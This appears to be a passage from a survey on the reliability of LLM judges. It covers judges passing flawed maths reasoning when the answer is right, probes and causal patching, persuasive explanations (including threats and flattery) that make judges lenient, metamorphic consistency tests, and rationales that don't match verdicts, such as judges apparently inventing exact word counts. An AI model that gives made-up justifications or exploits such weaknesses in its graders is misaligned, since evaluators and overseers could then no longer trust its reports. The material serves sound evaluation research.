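A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It multiplies each activation by a weight and uses the sum to predict a property of the text, such as whether the reasoning is valid. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples and then test the probe on new ones. If it does well, the activations contain information about that property, but the model may not be using it.

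Sun and colleagues recorded the judge's activations at the end of each solution, just before it began its evaluation. They trained a probe to distinguish sound solutions the judge had passed from VAIR solutions it had rejected. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was right about 89% of the time on new examples from these two groups, but less than half the time on VAIR solutions the judge had passed.

The paper also describes probes trained on activations from ten points in the judge's reasoning. For solutions that fooled GPT-oss-20B, the estimated probability that their reasoning was valid started near 0.5 and rose above 0.8 just before the verdict. The paper concludes that a right answer gradually overrides the model's internal representation of bad reasoning.

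The probe may have learned to predict the judge's verdict, which would be a simpler explanation. In the training examples, the reasoning was valid whenever the judge passed the solution and invalid whenever it didn't. A probe that predicted the verdict would classify the reasoning as valid in cases where the judge was fooled, because the judge is about to pass them, and it would become more confident as the verdict approached. Sun and colleagues checked that a probe trained on random labels failed, but that doesn't rule out this explanation.

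A probe trained on all three groups is more informative, because the verdict no longer reveals the label. For GPT-oss-20B, the probe was still close to chance on the fooled cases overall, but its results varied by the kind of flaw. The table shows how often the model's verdict and the probe correctly identified VAIR solutions as invalid.

| Flaw | GPT-oss-20B, verdict | GPT-oss-20B, probe | Qwen3-235B, verdict | Qwen3-235B, probe |
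|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | 94% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Missing premise | 68% | 66% | 73% | 78% |
| Shuffled reasoning | 23% | 84% | 50% | 93% |
| Missing reasoning | 41% | 57% | 38% | 70% |

If both percentages for GPT-oss-20B cover the same shuffled solutions, the probe must have recognised at least 79% of those that the model passed. This is hard to reconcile with the near-chance result, and it suggests that the activations still carry signs of the disorder when the answer is right. The model may be making excuses for the disorder, as Sun and colleagues suggest, or it may detect the odd order without treating it as an error. With missing premises, the probe did little better than the verdicts, so the models may have failed to detect those.

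### Replacing the answer inside the model

Probes can show only that activations correlate with validity. Sun and colleagues used *causal patching* to find out which activations influence the verdict. With this method, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one respect, save some activations from one run, and insert them at the same place in the other. If the output changes, those activations affect it.

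The researchers took VAIR solutions that a judge had wrongly accepted and added 1 to the final answer, changing 8 to 9, for example. They saved the activations for the wrong answer and inserted them while the judge processed the original solution. The text still ended in 8, but the rest of the model received the activations for 9. The table shows how often the verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

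| Judge | Answer changed in the text | Activations replaced in every layer | Activations replaced in one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 70% | 56% | 14% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81% | 81% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 51% | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 87% | 86% | 44% |

Replacing the activations in every layer flipped between 52% and 86% of the verdicts, so the answer clearly influences the verdict. But a judge should reject a solution with a wrong answer, and inserting the activations for a wrong answer has much the same effect as writing one in the text, which is why the first two columns are so similar. The flips therefore don't show that the right answer had kept the judge from detecting the flaw in the reasoning.

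Showing that would require the patched judge to start identifying the planted flaw. Sun and colleagues report that patched judges penalised flaws much more often, but their example shows why this result is ambiguous. GPT-oss-20B had passed a circular solution to an algebra problem. After patching, it rejected the solution because one coefficient was 22 instead of 21, and the quoted part of its trace contains no objection to the circular reasoning. Sun and colleagues count this as a strict rejection. Measuring explanation recovery on the patched runs would show how many of the new rejections identified the planted flaw.

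Some verdicts didn't flip. When the text itself contained the wrong answer, GPT-oss-20B still passed 30% of these solutions and Qwen3-4B passed about half. In those cases the judges missed both the flaw and the wrong answer, so they can't have passed the solutions by confirming a right answer. The four models are weaker than the best closed ones, which may fail for other reasons.

### Is training to blame?

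Sun and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from training that rewards models for right answers, which gives them a lot of practice at producing solutions but little at checking them. They acknowledge that they didn't test this. A direct test would compare a model's results on VAIR before and after such training.

The tests on VAIR included three process reward models, which developers train to score each step of a solution, and one general judging model. These four scored between 42% and 68% and had the same trouble with missing steps, so training a model to check steps does not by itself solve the problem.

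Right answers may still affect this training indirectly. Developers often label a step automatically by having a model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the right answer. A strong model can fill in a missing step and still reach that answer, so the step after the gap can get a good label even though it doesn't follow from the earlier steps.

### Judging their own bad explanations

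A planted flaw may be too subtle or debatable to penalise, so it's useful to test judges on explanations that are wrong on purpose. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to answer questions correctly but explain the answers wrongly, without hinting that the explanations were wrong. Their prompt gave the example that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. They then showed each model its own response and asked whether the response had the correct answer but incorrect or misleading reasoning.

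The models said yes 79% of the time. GPT-4o always did, and GPT-5 only 47% of the time. When the researchers asked for explanations that were incomplete instead of wrong, the models recognised only 46% as incomplete, about as many as by guessing. The question defined an incomplete explanation as one that lacks a key step, so the judges had more guidance on this point than in the first VAIR test.

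A "no", however, may mean either that the judge missed the bad reasoning or that the same model wrote a sound explanation despite its instructions. Nobody independently labelled the explanations, so the results don't show which happened. GPT-5's figure is also based on only about 40 responses, judging by its margin of error.

High scores are hard to interpret too, because the consistent answer was always "yes." GPT-4o also answered yes 92% of the time when the researchers asked whether its correct explanations were correct. A model that tends to answer yes to any question would score well on both tests. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from real consistency.

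They also warn against treating consistency as a sign of reliability. Across a wider set of 12 tests, models whose judgments agreed more with their own earlier outputs were more likely to repeat medical mistakes that physicians had identified. This pattern appeared when comparing different models, but not when comparing topics within one model, and it doesn't show that consistency causes the mistakes. Still, a model's approval of its own work is weak evidence that the work is sound.

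### When the reasoning supports a wrong answer

In VAIR, judges often ignore bad reasoning because the answer is right. If judges relied only on the answer, adding an explanation to a wrong answer should not change their verdict. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026) tested this by showing judges the same answers with and without the reasoning that had produced them. The judges had to reply "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct and "uncertain" otherwise, with no reasoning of their own.

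The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. The shares are calculated from Tu and colleagues' results.

| Judge | Qwen3-8B's answers, alone | Qwen3-8B's answers, with reasoning | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, alone | DeepSeek-V3.1's answers, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 23% | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 17% | 87% |
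| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 18% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 12% | 63% |

Reasoning from the small model Qwen3-8B misled the weakest judge but helped two of the stronger ones. In one example, Qwen3-8B answered that Toyota first came to the United States in 1958, but the reference answer was 1957. It mentioned in its reasoning that some sources gave 1957, which is a useful clue for a judge that reads closely.

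Reasoning from DeepSeek-V3.1 misled every judge, including DeepSeek-V3.1 itself. Tu and colleagues suggest that its reasoning looks more plausible and better organised, but they didn't test this directly. DeepSeek-V3.1 was also right twice as often as Qwen3-8B (46% compared with 23%), so judges could reasonably give its answers more credit, but that doesn't justify accepting about nine in ten of its wrong answers.

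On an easy set of questions, the same failure can look like an improvement. Qwen3-8B answered 94% of 500 GSM8K problems correctly. Adding the reasoning raised the same model's accuracy at judging these answers from 75% to 95%. But it now judged nearly every answer with certainty, and it accepted 26 of the 30 wrong answers, up from 12.

To see what the judges were reacting to, Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements into the reasoning, such as that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. When the statements came at the start, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 24% to 1%. About 45% of the answers were correct, so both judges were now rejecting most of the correct ones. The same statements at the end lowered GPT-4o's rate only to 39%.

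Irrelevant statements don't make an answer less likely to be right, although they might make a judge trust the source less. Making the statements false usually lowered acceptance a little further, but GPT-4o accepted more answers when all four statements were false than when all four were true. These judges seem to have relied on how coherent the text was instead of checking its content, much like the proof graders that gave marks for following the right outline.

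Judges that reason before giving a verdict may be harder to mislead. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) found that, under changes designed to expose biases, verdicts were about 91% consistent for models that reasoned first and about 85% for those that didn't. But the judges in the VAIR study also reasoned at length, with reasoning effort set to high, and still passed many flawed solutions.

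### Do explanations confuse judges or make them lenient?

An explanation could mislead a judge by making right and wrong answers harder to tell apart, or by making the judge more willing to accept both. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, separated these effects. They tested 14 judges on questions about images, such as charts and medical scans. Each judge saw the image, the question and a proposed answer, with or without an explanation by GPT-5.4 mini. The main test used 180 answers, 96 wrong and 84 right.

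| What the judge saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| With a plain explanation | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| With the step-by-step reasoning behind the answer | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| With a deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The persuasive arguments used 41 techniques, including threats and flattery, but on average they worked no better than a plain explanation. Overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points because most of the changes cancelled out. With a plain explanation, the average judge accepted about 12 more wrong answers but also about 9 more right ones, a net loss of 3 correct judgments in 180.

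Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, a standard way to separate a judge's ability from its leniency. If *W* is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects and *R* is the share of right answers that it rejects, then:

*d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*)

*c* = ½[*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)]

The function *z* converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d′* means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and a lower *c* means it accepts answers more readily. With the averages in the table, a plain explanation raises *d′* from about 0.54 to 0.61 and lowers *c* from about −0.46 to −0.84.

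Cai and colleagues calculated the changes judge by judge and found the same pattern. All three kinds of explanation clearly lowered *c*, meaning that judges became more lenient on average. The average change in *d′* was too small to distinguish from zero, so judges did not become noticeably better or worse at the task.

Vague filler that could fit any item made the judges slightly stricter, and an explanation borrowed from a different item made them much stricter, so they weren't just responding to more text. They evidently noticed whether an explanation fitted the question and answer, but they often gave a good fit more weight than what the image showed. After reading a plausible explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% of the wrong answers they had labelled "definitely incorrect" when they saw the answer alone, compared with 10% after reading the filler.

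On a separate set of 70 easy questions, the judges answered 93% correctly themselves, yet persuasive arguments still reduced their rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%. Not knowing the answer therefore isn't the whole explanation either. A judge that solved each problem and compared answers would not behave this way.

The effect varied widely between judges. Open-weight models lost about 20 points on wrong answers in the main test, while four of the six closed models lost between 4 and 13. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though explanations misled GPT-5.6 Luna on another dataset. Most of these tests used the lowest reasoning setting available, but the effect persisted when Cai and colleagues asked judges to reason before giving a verdict.

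They also tried five warnings and instructions on ten of the judges. Telling the judge to be conservative about accepting answers worked best, raising the rejection of wrong answers by 25% in relative terms, followed by telling it to work out its own answer first, which raised it by 13%. The instruction to be conservative helped Gemma 3-12B by 23 percentage points but made InternVL3.5-8B slightly worse, so anyone using such a prompt would need to test it on the judge they use.

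## Does a verdict change only when it should?

Transformation consistency compares a judge's verdicts before and after a controlled change. Unlike explanation recovery, it doesn't require a known flaw, and it can reveal a mistake even if nobody knows the right answer. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*, which T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu proposed in 1998. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) illustrates it with squaring. A tester may not know the square of a long number, but the number and its negative must have the same square. If a program returns different results for the two, at least one is wrong.

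The rule that connects the two outputs is called a *metamorphic relation*. A person writes it once, and a computer can then apply it to any number of inputs.

### Three kinds of relation

For a judge, a relation specifies what should happen to the verdict when the item changes. Some changes should not affect the verdict, and some should reverse it. With others, such as swapping the positions of two answers, the verdict should follow the preferred answer to its new position. The table shows examples from the notebook problem, where the flawed solution gives Maya £6 in change instead of £8.

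| Relation | Change | Verdict before | Verdict after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Paraphrase the steps, add blank lines or rename Maya "Priya" | "Flawed" | "Flawed" |
| Reverse | Correct lines 3 and 4 | "Flawed" | "Correct" |
| Reverse | Insert a subtraction error into a sound solution | "Correct" | "Flawed" |
| Reverse | Replace "Is the solution right?" with "Is the solution wrong?" | "No" | "Yes" |
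| Carry along | Swap a flawed solution A and a sound solution B | "B is better" | "A is better" |

Inserting an error into a solution should reverse the verdict only if the solution was sound, because a flawed solution with a second error is still flawed. The order swaps described earlier are carry-along tests, and *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* also tests position and length.

### Plain and strict consistency

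Let *J*(*x*) be the judge's verdict on item *x*, and let *y* be the correct verdict. *T* is a change to the item, and *g* is what that change should do to the verdict: nothing for a paraphrase, a reversal for an inserted error, and an exchange of A and B for a swap. Then:

Plain consistency = share of items with *J*(*T*(*x*)) = *g*(*J*(*x*))

Strict consistency = share of items with *J*(*x*) = *y* and *J*(*T*(*x*)) = *g*(*y*) for every change *T*

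Plain consistency needs no answer key, but strict consistency does. To see why both matter, suppose that half of a set of items are sound and half are flawed. Each item also has a paraphrase and a version with the opposite correct verdict, made by inserting or correcting an error. Here is how three useless judges would score:

| Judge | Accuracy | Plain consistency, paraphrase | Plain consistency, reversal | Strict consistency |
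|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "valid" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 12.5% |
| Always gives the wrong verdict | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A judge that always answers "valid" passes every test in which the verdict should stay the same. It fails reversal tests, in which the verdict should change, but a judge that is always wrong passes them because its verdicts change exactly when they should.

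Strict consistency catches all three, but the score falls as the number of versions grows. A judge that is right 95% of the time, with independent mistakes, would be right on both an item and one changed version about 90% of the time. With ten changed versions, it would be right on the item and every version only 57% of the time. Strict scores are therefore comparable only between tests with the same number of versions.

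The choice of edits matters too. The judge that reacts to missing pound signs passes the renaming test, since renaming Maya doesn't add any. It would also pass the reversal test, for the wrong reason, if whoever corrected lines 3 and 4 added pound signs as well.

### When the change itself is faulty

A judge can also fail a test because the test is wrong. If a paraphrase changes the meaning of a sentence, a different verdict may be correct.

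Terragni's group encountered this problem when it ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three older language models, which failed 18% of the tests on average. The researchers checked 937 failures by hand and found that only about 62% were real. If those failures were typical, the true failure rate was closer to 11%. The tests covered general language tasks rather than judging, but paraphrases of a judge's input can go wrong in the same way.

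In the main tests of *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source library from the RAND Corporation, GPT-4o mini rewrote responses to reverse the correct verdict or to change the wording, the length, or only the spacing and indentation. As safeguards, Gemini 3 Pro checked that each new version fit its intended label, and a person could accept, edit or reject it.

Reviewers accepted the rewritten responses without edits, but they had to modify 14 of the 16 agent transcripts that were supposed to contain a new violation, mainly because of safety restrictions in the model that wrote the transcripts.

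The table shows how often four judges, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, gave the expected label on average.

| Benchmark | Correct verdict reversed | Paraphrase | Layout changes | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FORTRESS (misuse of models) | 50% | 58% | 73–83% | 83% |
| HarmBench (harmful content) | 63% | 72% | 50–62% | 68% |
| Persuade (essays graded 1–6) | Not tested | 60% | 35–53% | 38% |

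*Judge Reliability Harness* concludes that layout changes disrupt judges more than changes in meaning or wording. The essay results don't support this, because the judges did about as badly on exact copies as on essays with a new layout. On FORTRESS, the judges handled layout changes better than paraphrases. Each test had only about ten items, so one item could move a judge's score by about ten points.

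The FORTRESS reversal score of 50% is more worrying, since guessing between two labels would give the same result. The judges did better on the agent transcripts, where three of them caught 14 of the 16 violations and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. Opus 4.5 had replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose written reasoning often did not match the score it returned.

### Changes made for a particular judge

How a verdict should change after an edit depends on the criterion the judge is scoring. Adding relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage, so a fixed list of edits can't give one correct response for both criteria.

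Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, instead had Claude Opus 5 read a description of each judge and some sample inputs, then devise tests for it. For a toxicity judge, Claude took a neutral summary of a council meeting and added a remark that belittled a neighbourhood association without profanity, a change that should not lower the toxicity score. A judge that gives everything the same score would pass this test, but SANE also tests whether a judge uses enough of its scale.

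To catch faulty tests, three runs of GPT-5.2 vote on whether the planned change suits the judge's purpose, whether the new text carries out the plan, and whether the expected response applies to that text. The chance that a candidate passes all three checks is:

0.812 × 0.708 × 0.987 ≈ 0.57

Most of the losses came from texts that didn't carry out the plan. Tests from *Judge Reliability Harness* passed the same checks at a similar rate, about 0.61. No human checked GPT-5.2's votes, so its error rate is unknown.

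Across judges of five qualities, SANE produced 77 usable groups of tests, of which 31 (40%) exposed at least one fault. *Judge Reliability Harness* produced 21, of which 10 (48%) did. SANE's groups were slightly less likely to expose a fault, but more of them did so in total. They also found faults in the judges of professionalism and toxicity, where the fixed list in *Judge Reliability Harness* found none.

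Ludwick and Hsiao then compared both sets of tests with human labels, using 11 judges that assessed whether a summary stuck to its source. The judges' ranking on SANE's tests had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking by human labels, compared with 0.10 for the fixed list. This is good evidence that tailored tests measure something useful, at least for this task.

### Stable verdicts and missed damage

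*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that can alter the judge's instructions and grading criteria as well as the question and answer. A separate model rejects faulty changes before they reach the judge, and users can inspect the rest. The tool also reruns the judge on unchanged items to measure how often verdicts change by chance.

When a judge scores a single answer, MAWILE includes damaging changes that should lower the score, but only if the score can still drop. It doesn't use these changes when a judge compares two answers, because damaging the better answer might not make it worse than the other.

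The results for GSM8K, the school-level maths problems, show why harmless changes aren't enough. The ranges cover two different models that wrote the changes.

| Judge | Accuracy | Changed on a rerun | Changed after a harmless edit | Damage detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |

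Gemma 3 4B resembles the judge that labels every solution "valid". Its accuracy was about 90% and its verdicts were stable, but it missed about nine in ten damaged solutions. The two stronger judges scored almost perfectly on accuracy and stability, yet they missed between a third and three-fifths of the damaged solutions.

Some of the damage may have been too slight to justify failing a solution. The detection rates also depended on which model wrote the damaging changes, differing by an average of 7.5 points across the judges and datasets, while the rates for harmless edits differed by only 0.5 points. But the judges had to check both the reasoning and the answer, so the misses fit the earlier finding that judges often pass bad reasoning when the answer is right.

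A judge's scores can also depend on the order of the grading criteria in its instructions. On MT-Bench, reordering the criteria changed 15.9% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores by more than one point out of ten, compared with 4.0% when the judge was rerun with the same order. One answer's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested whether judges that decide if an AI agent has followed a safety policy change their verdicts when the policy is reworded but its meaning stays the same, for example when its exceptions are moved to the front. Three people checked that each new version had the same scope, exceptions and burden of proof, among other things. The researchers also tested whether verdicts changed when a strict policy became lenient, since a judge that ignored the policy would pass every rewording test.

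Rewording the policy changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed on reruns. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71%, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", so the judges were clearly using the policy. The change in meaning had a much larger effect than the rewording in Weng and colleagues' own figures, although they describe the two effects as comparable in strength. GPT-5.6-sol, a larger model, changed no more verdicts when the policy was reworded than it did on reruns.

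### Rewriting the logic

Formal logic offers a stricter way to keep the meaning the same. "All birds can fly" is equivalent to "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", so replacing one with the other doesn't change which conclusions follow. In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) built 20 relations from equivalences and other changes that preserve the logic, and tested whether models could decide if a conclusion followed from a set of premises. A judge has to make the same decision about each step of a proof, although the models in this study weren't grading anyone's work.

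Every problem exists both in words and in first-order logic, a formal language for statements about some or all members of a group. The method works like this:

1. A program rewrites the formula using one of the relations.
2. A language model translates the changed part back into words.
3. The tested model answers the original and the new version separately, choosing "true", "false" or "unknown".
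4. The program records a violation if the two answers differ.

The table shows the four types of change and how often each altered the answer, averaged over six models. In most of the examples, the original premise is that all social media applications have chat or video features.

| What changes | Relations | Example | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The form of a statement | 10 | "Every application either is not a social media application or has chat or video features" | 24.8% |
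| Names | 2 | "Social media application" becomes "object with property P" | 33.1% |
| The set of premises | 5 | A premise appears twice, or the premises are in a new order | 16.3% |
| The conclusion | 3 | The conclusion gains "or five times five equals one" | 33.8% |

The 3,091 pairs of problems came from three logic benchmarks, although 86% came from just one of them, FOLIO. These are the results for each model when it reasoned step by step:

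| Model | Right on the original | Right on both | Answers differ | Same wrong answer on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 56.8% | 26.8% | 16.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 61.0% | 20.8% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 52.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 19.6% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 56.2% | 22.1% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 56.7% | 29.4% | 13.9% |

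Violation rates ranged from 20.84% to 29.44%. The models' accuracy on the original problems was 65% to 74%, but their strict consistency was only 52% to 61%. These models are no longer the latest, so the size of the drop may be different for current ones.

The last three columns add up to 100% because two answers either differ, match and are right, or match and are wrong. Plain consistency is the sum of "right on both" and "same wrong answer on both". For GPT-5.2 it was 73%, and more than a fifth of those consistent answers were wrong.

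### Do the violations show bad reasoning?

The logic guarantees that the formulas are equivalent, but not that the translation into words is correct. *LGMT* (Zhou, Fang and Zheng, 2026), a companion paper on the software, describes several safeguards. The theorem prover Z3 checks the relations, the translator leaves unchanged sentences alone, and a separate model can compare each translated sentence with its formula.

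Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 of the 4,613 violations to estimate how many were false alarms. GPT-5.4 flagged 54 as suspicious, and human reviewers found that five of those were false alarms, four caused by faulty translations and one by a misread answer. That is 1.4% of the sample. But the reviewers checked only the flagged cases, so the rate would be higher if GPT-5.4 missed any faulty translations.

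A correct translation can still be harder to understand than the original. For example, one conclusion described a place as southeast of Baku, but the rewritten version says that something "bears relation SoutheastOf to baku". A model might reason validly about the original and then fail to understand the new wording.

In *When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tried to separate inconsistent answers from those that changed because the problem got harder. They rewrote the rules in logic problems without changing the logic, and 21.1% to 37.5% of the models' answers changed. That was about 20 percentage points more than the share that changed when the models answered the same problem again, so chance doesn't explain most of the changes. But accuracy also fell by up to 20 points, so the rewritten problems were probably harder.

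They therefore compared rewritten versions with each other. Qwen3-Next-80B's answers still differed on 18% to 19% of problems, compared with 2.6% on reruns. Between two such versions, 12.5% of OpenAI o3's answers went from right to wrong and 10.8% went from wrong to right. If difficulty were the main cause, the changes should have gone mostly one way. The models seem to have been sensitive to the form of the problem even when the difficulty was similar.

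Asking a model to reason step by step can make its answers less consistent but more often correct. When Zhou and colleagues did this with DeepSeek Reasoner, its violation rate rose from 20.7% to 29.4%. But its strict consistency, the share of cases where it was right on both versions, rose from 50% to 57%, because it repeated wrong answers half as often. Choosing between the two prompts by plain consistency would therefore have favored the worse one. Adding worked examples to the step-by-step prompt brought the violation rate back down to 20.5% and raised strict consistency to 70%.

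### Preferences that contradict each other

Judges that compare answers can contradict themselves in other ways. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced Sage, a test that needs no human labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares all 15 possible pairs of answers to a question in both orders, and may declare a tie. Sage reports two measures:

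Instability = pairs whose verdict doesn't carry over when the order is swapped / 15

Ranking violations = fewest of the 30 verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking

In the easy version, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard version, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they are much closer in quality. The hard version resembles picking the best of several attempts by one model, a common use of judges in training. The table shows the average instability of some of the 13 judges and of human annotators.

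| Judge | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.7% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.5% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| Human annotators | 14.5% | 33.2% |

According to the abstract, both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of hard cases, but in the detailed results GPT-5-Chat's rate is 43.6%. The human figures come from a sample of 50 questions. Different people judged the two orders, so these figures include disagreement between people, and one person judging both orders might have been more consistent.

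Some instability on the hard pairs may be harmless. If two answers are almost equally good, a judge might pick one the first time and declare a tie the second, which Sage counts as a failure. Conversely, a judge that always declared a tie would get a perfect score on both measures.

Feng and colleagues tried several ways to make judges more consistent on the hard pairs:

- **Fine-tuning:** five of six judges with special training were 21% to 35% less unstable than the models they were built on, in relative terms. The sixth got worse. Even the best of them was still unstable on 44% of pairs.
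- **Panels:** combining the verdicts of three models lowered instability by only 2% to 4% compared with the best member.
- **Debates:** having copies of Qwen3-4B discuss the answers raised its instability from 39% to 65%. Debate appeared to help a larger Qwen model, but only against a starting figure of 65%. The main results give that model 41%, which is better than its score after debate.
- **Deeper reasoning:** gpt-oss-120b became somewhat more consistent at higher reasoning settings.
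- **A fixed rubric:** having the judge write its criteria once per question, then use them for every pair, lowered instability by 16%.

The improvement from fixed rubrics suggests that judges sometimes change their criteria from one pair to the next. Most of the instability remained, though, so changing criteria can't fully explain it. Reasoning may matter more when a judge would not otherwise reason at all. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Qwen 3 4B's consistency after a swap rose from 83% to 91% when it reasoned first.

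A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar found that judges assessing summaries had average violation rates of only 0.8% to 4.1%, yet between 33% and 67% of the documents had at least one such cycle.

Models can also contradict themselves when a question is reversed. In *Prompt-Reverse Inconsistency*, Ahn and Yin (2025) gave GPT-4 a maths problem with five possible answers. It chose C when asked for the correct answers, and C, D and E when asked for the incorrect ones. On a scale from 0 (the two responses fully agree) to 100 (they don't agree at all), GPT-4 averaged 40 across three datasets, and five open-weight models averaged between 60 and 80. The models are old, and those that did worst on this test also tended to struggle with negation, so part of the problem may be that they misread the question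 rather than misjudge the answers.

### What failing and passing are worth

If a judge bases its verdict only on whether the reasoning is valid, an edit that doesn't affect validity shouldn't change the verdict. If the verdict does change, that is evidence that something irrelevant influenced the judge, provided that the edit really preserved validity and the verdict varies less when the judge is rerun on the same text. The change doesn't show which of the two verdicts came from bad reasoning, because the judge may have checked the original properly and made a mistake only on the edited version.

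Failures also show the minimum number of errors, even without an answer key. When two versions have the same correct answer and a model gives different ones, at least one is wrong. GPT-5.2's violation rate of 26.8% in the logic tests therefore means that at least 13.4% of its answers across the two versions were wrong. But a model with a violation rate of zero could still have made any number of errors.

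In the same results, a single consistency test helped only slightly to identify which answers were correct. GPT-5.2 answered 73% of the original problems correctly. That figure was 78% when its answer to the second version matched and 62% when it differed.

Passing a test rules out only the shortcuts that would have made the judge fail it. A judge with a consistent bad habit can pass order-swap and renaming tests, so these reveal little about the reasoning behind a correct answer. Reversal tests are harder to pass by accident, but a judge that checks only the final answer would still catch every inserted error that changes it. Exposing such a judge requires flaws that leave the final answer unchanged, like those Sun and colleagues used.

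## Are the reasons a judge gives the ones behind its verdict?

A judge can write a valid rationale that it didn't use to reach its verdict. For example, the judge that reacts to missing pound signs cites the subtraction error, even though the missing signs prompted its verdict. This can happen because a language model generates its response one token at a time and still has access to the whole item when it starts the explanation, so it can output "flawed" first and look for an error afterwards.

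Asking for the rationale before the verdict doesn't rule this out. The missing pound signs may already have biased the model towards "flawed", so that it keeps looking until it finds an error. A verdict given first doesn't prove that the explanation was made up afterwards either, since the model may have done the subtraction internally before answering. The text can be identical in all of these cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to run the judge again, change something that shouldn't matter, or intervene inside the model, as Sun and colleagues did with causal patching.

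### The same verdict with different reasons

If a judge always reaches a verdict in the same way and accurately reports how, repeated runs should produce much the same rationale. *The Stability Trap* tested this on two AI tools for human resources departments, one that writes performance reviews and one that writes statements of workers' career goals. Four models wrote 320 of these documents from invented employee profiles. The same models then answered yes-or-no questions about every document, such as whether a review had at most 200 words, and justified each answer. They judged each document 90 times, with randomness set to the minimum.

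The paper measures the stability of verdicts by the share of runs that give the same answer. For the justifications, software extracts the core of each one (a number, a quotation or the main claim) and groups those that are nearly identical in meaning. Then:

Reasoning stability = justifications in the largest group / number of runs

Average agreement between verdicts was above 99% for both tools, on objective and subjective questions alike. Reasoning stability varied much more:

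| What the judge checked | Reasoning stability |
|---|---|
| Review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| Career statement is within its word limit | 30% |
| Career statement is action-oriented | 35% |
| Review avoids absolute terms such as "always" | 47% |
| Review has exactly the required fields | 72% |
| Career statement has a punchy headline | 83% |
| Review has at least two project examples | 96% |
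| Review includes a required phrase about growth | 99% |

The low score for word counts is the most worrying. A review has only one word count, so a judge that reports 185 words on one run and 192 on the next is wrong at least once. The most common number appeared in only 19% of the justifications on average, so at most about 19% gave the right count, if the software extracted the numbers properly. The verdicts may still be right, because 185 and 192 are both under 200. The judge may have estimated the length roughly and then made up an exact count.

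The 35% for action-oriented statements is much weaker evidence of a problem. A judge might cite "transform" on one run and "lead" on another, and both could be good reasons for the same answer. Two people who agreed about the statement might also choose different examples.

The method probably exaggerates such differences too. The paper made the grouping strict enough to separate 155 from 156 and used the same setting for sentences, so two wordings of one reason could end up in different groups. The paper suggests a similar explanation for the 72% on required fields, where judges may have listed the fields on some runs and written that all were present on others.

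High reasoning stability doesn't prove that a rationale is faithful, since a judge could give the same made-up reason 90 times. The study also didn't check whether the verdicts were correct. It recommends leaving word counts and other mechanical checks to ordinary code, which is sensible whether or not the judges' rationales are faithful.

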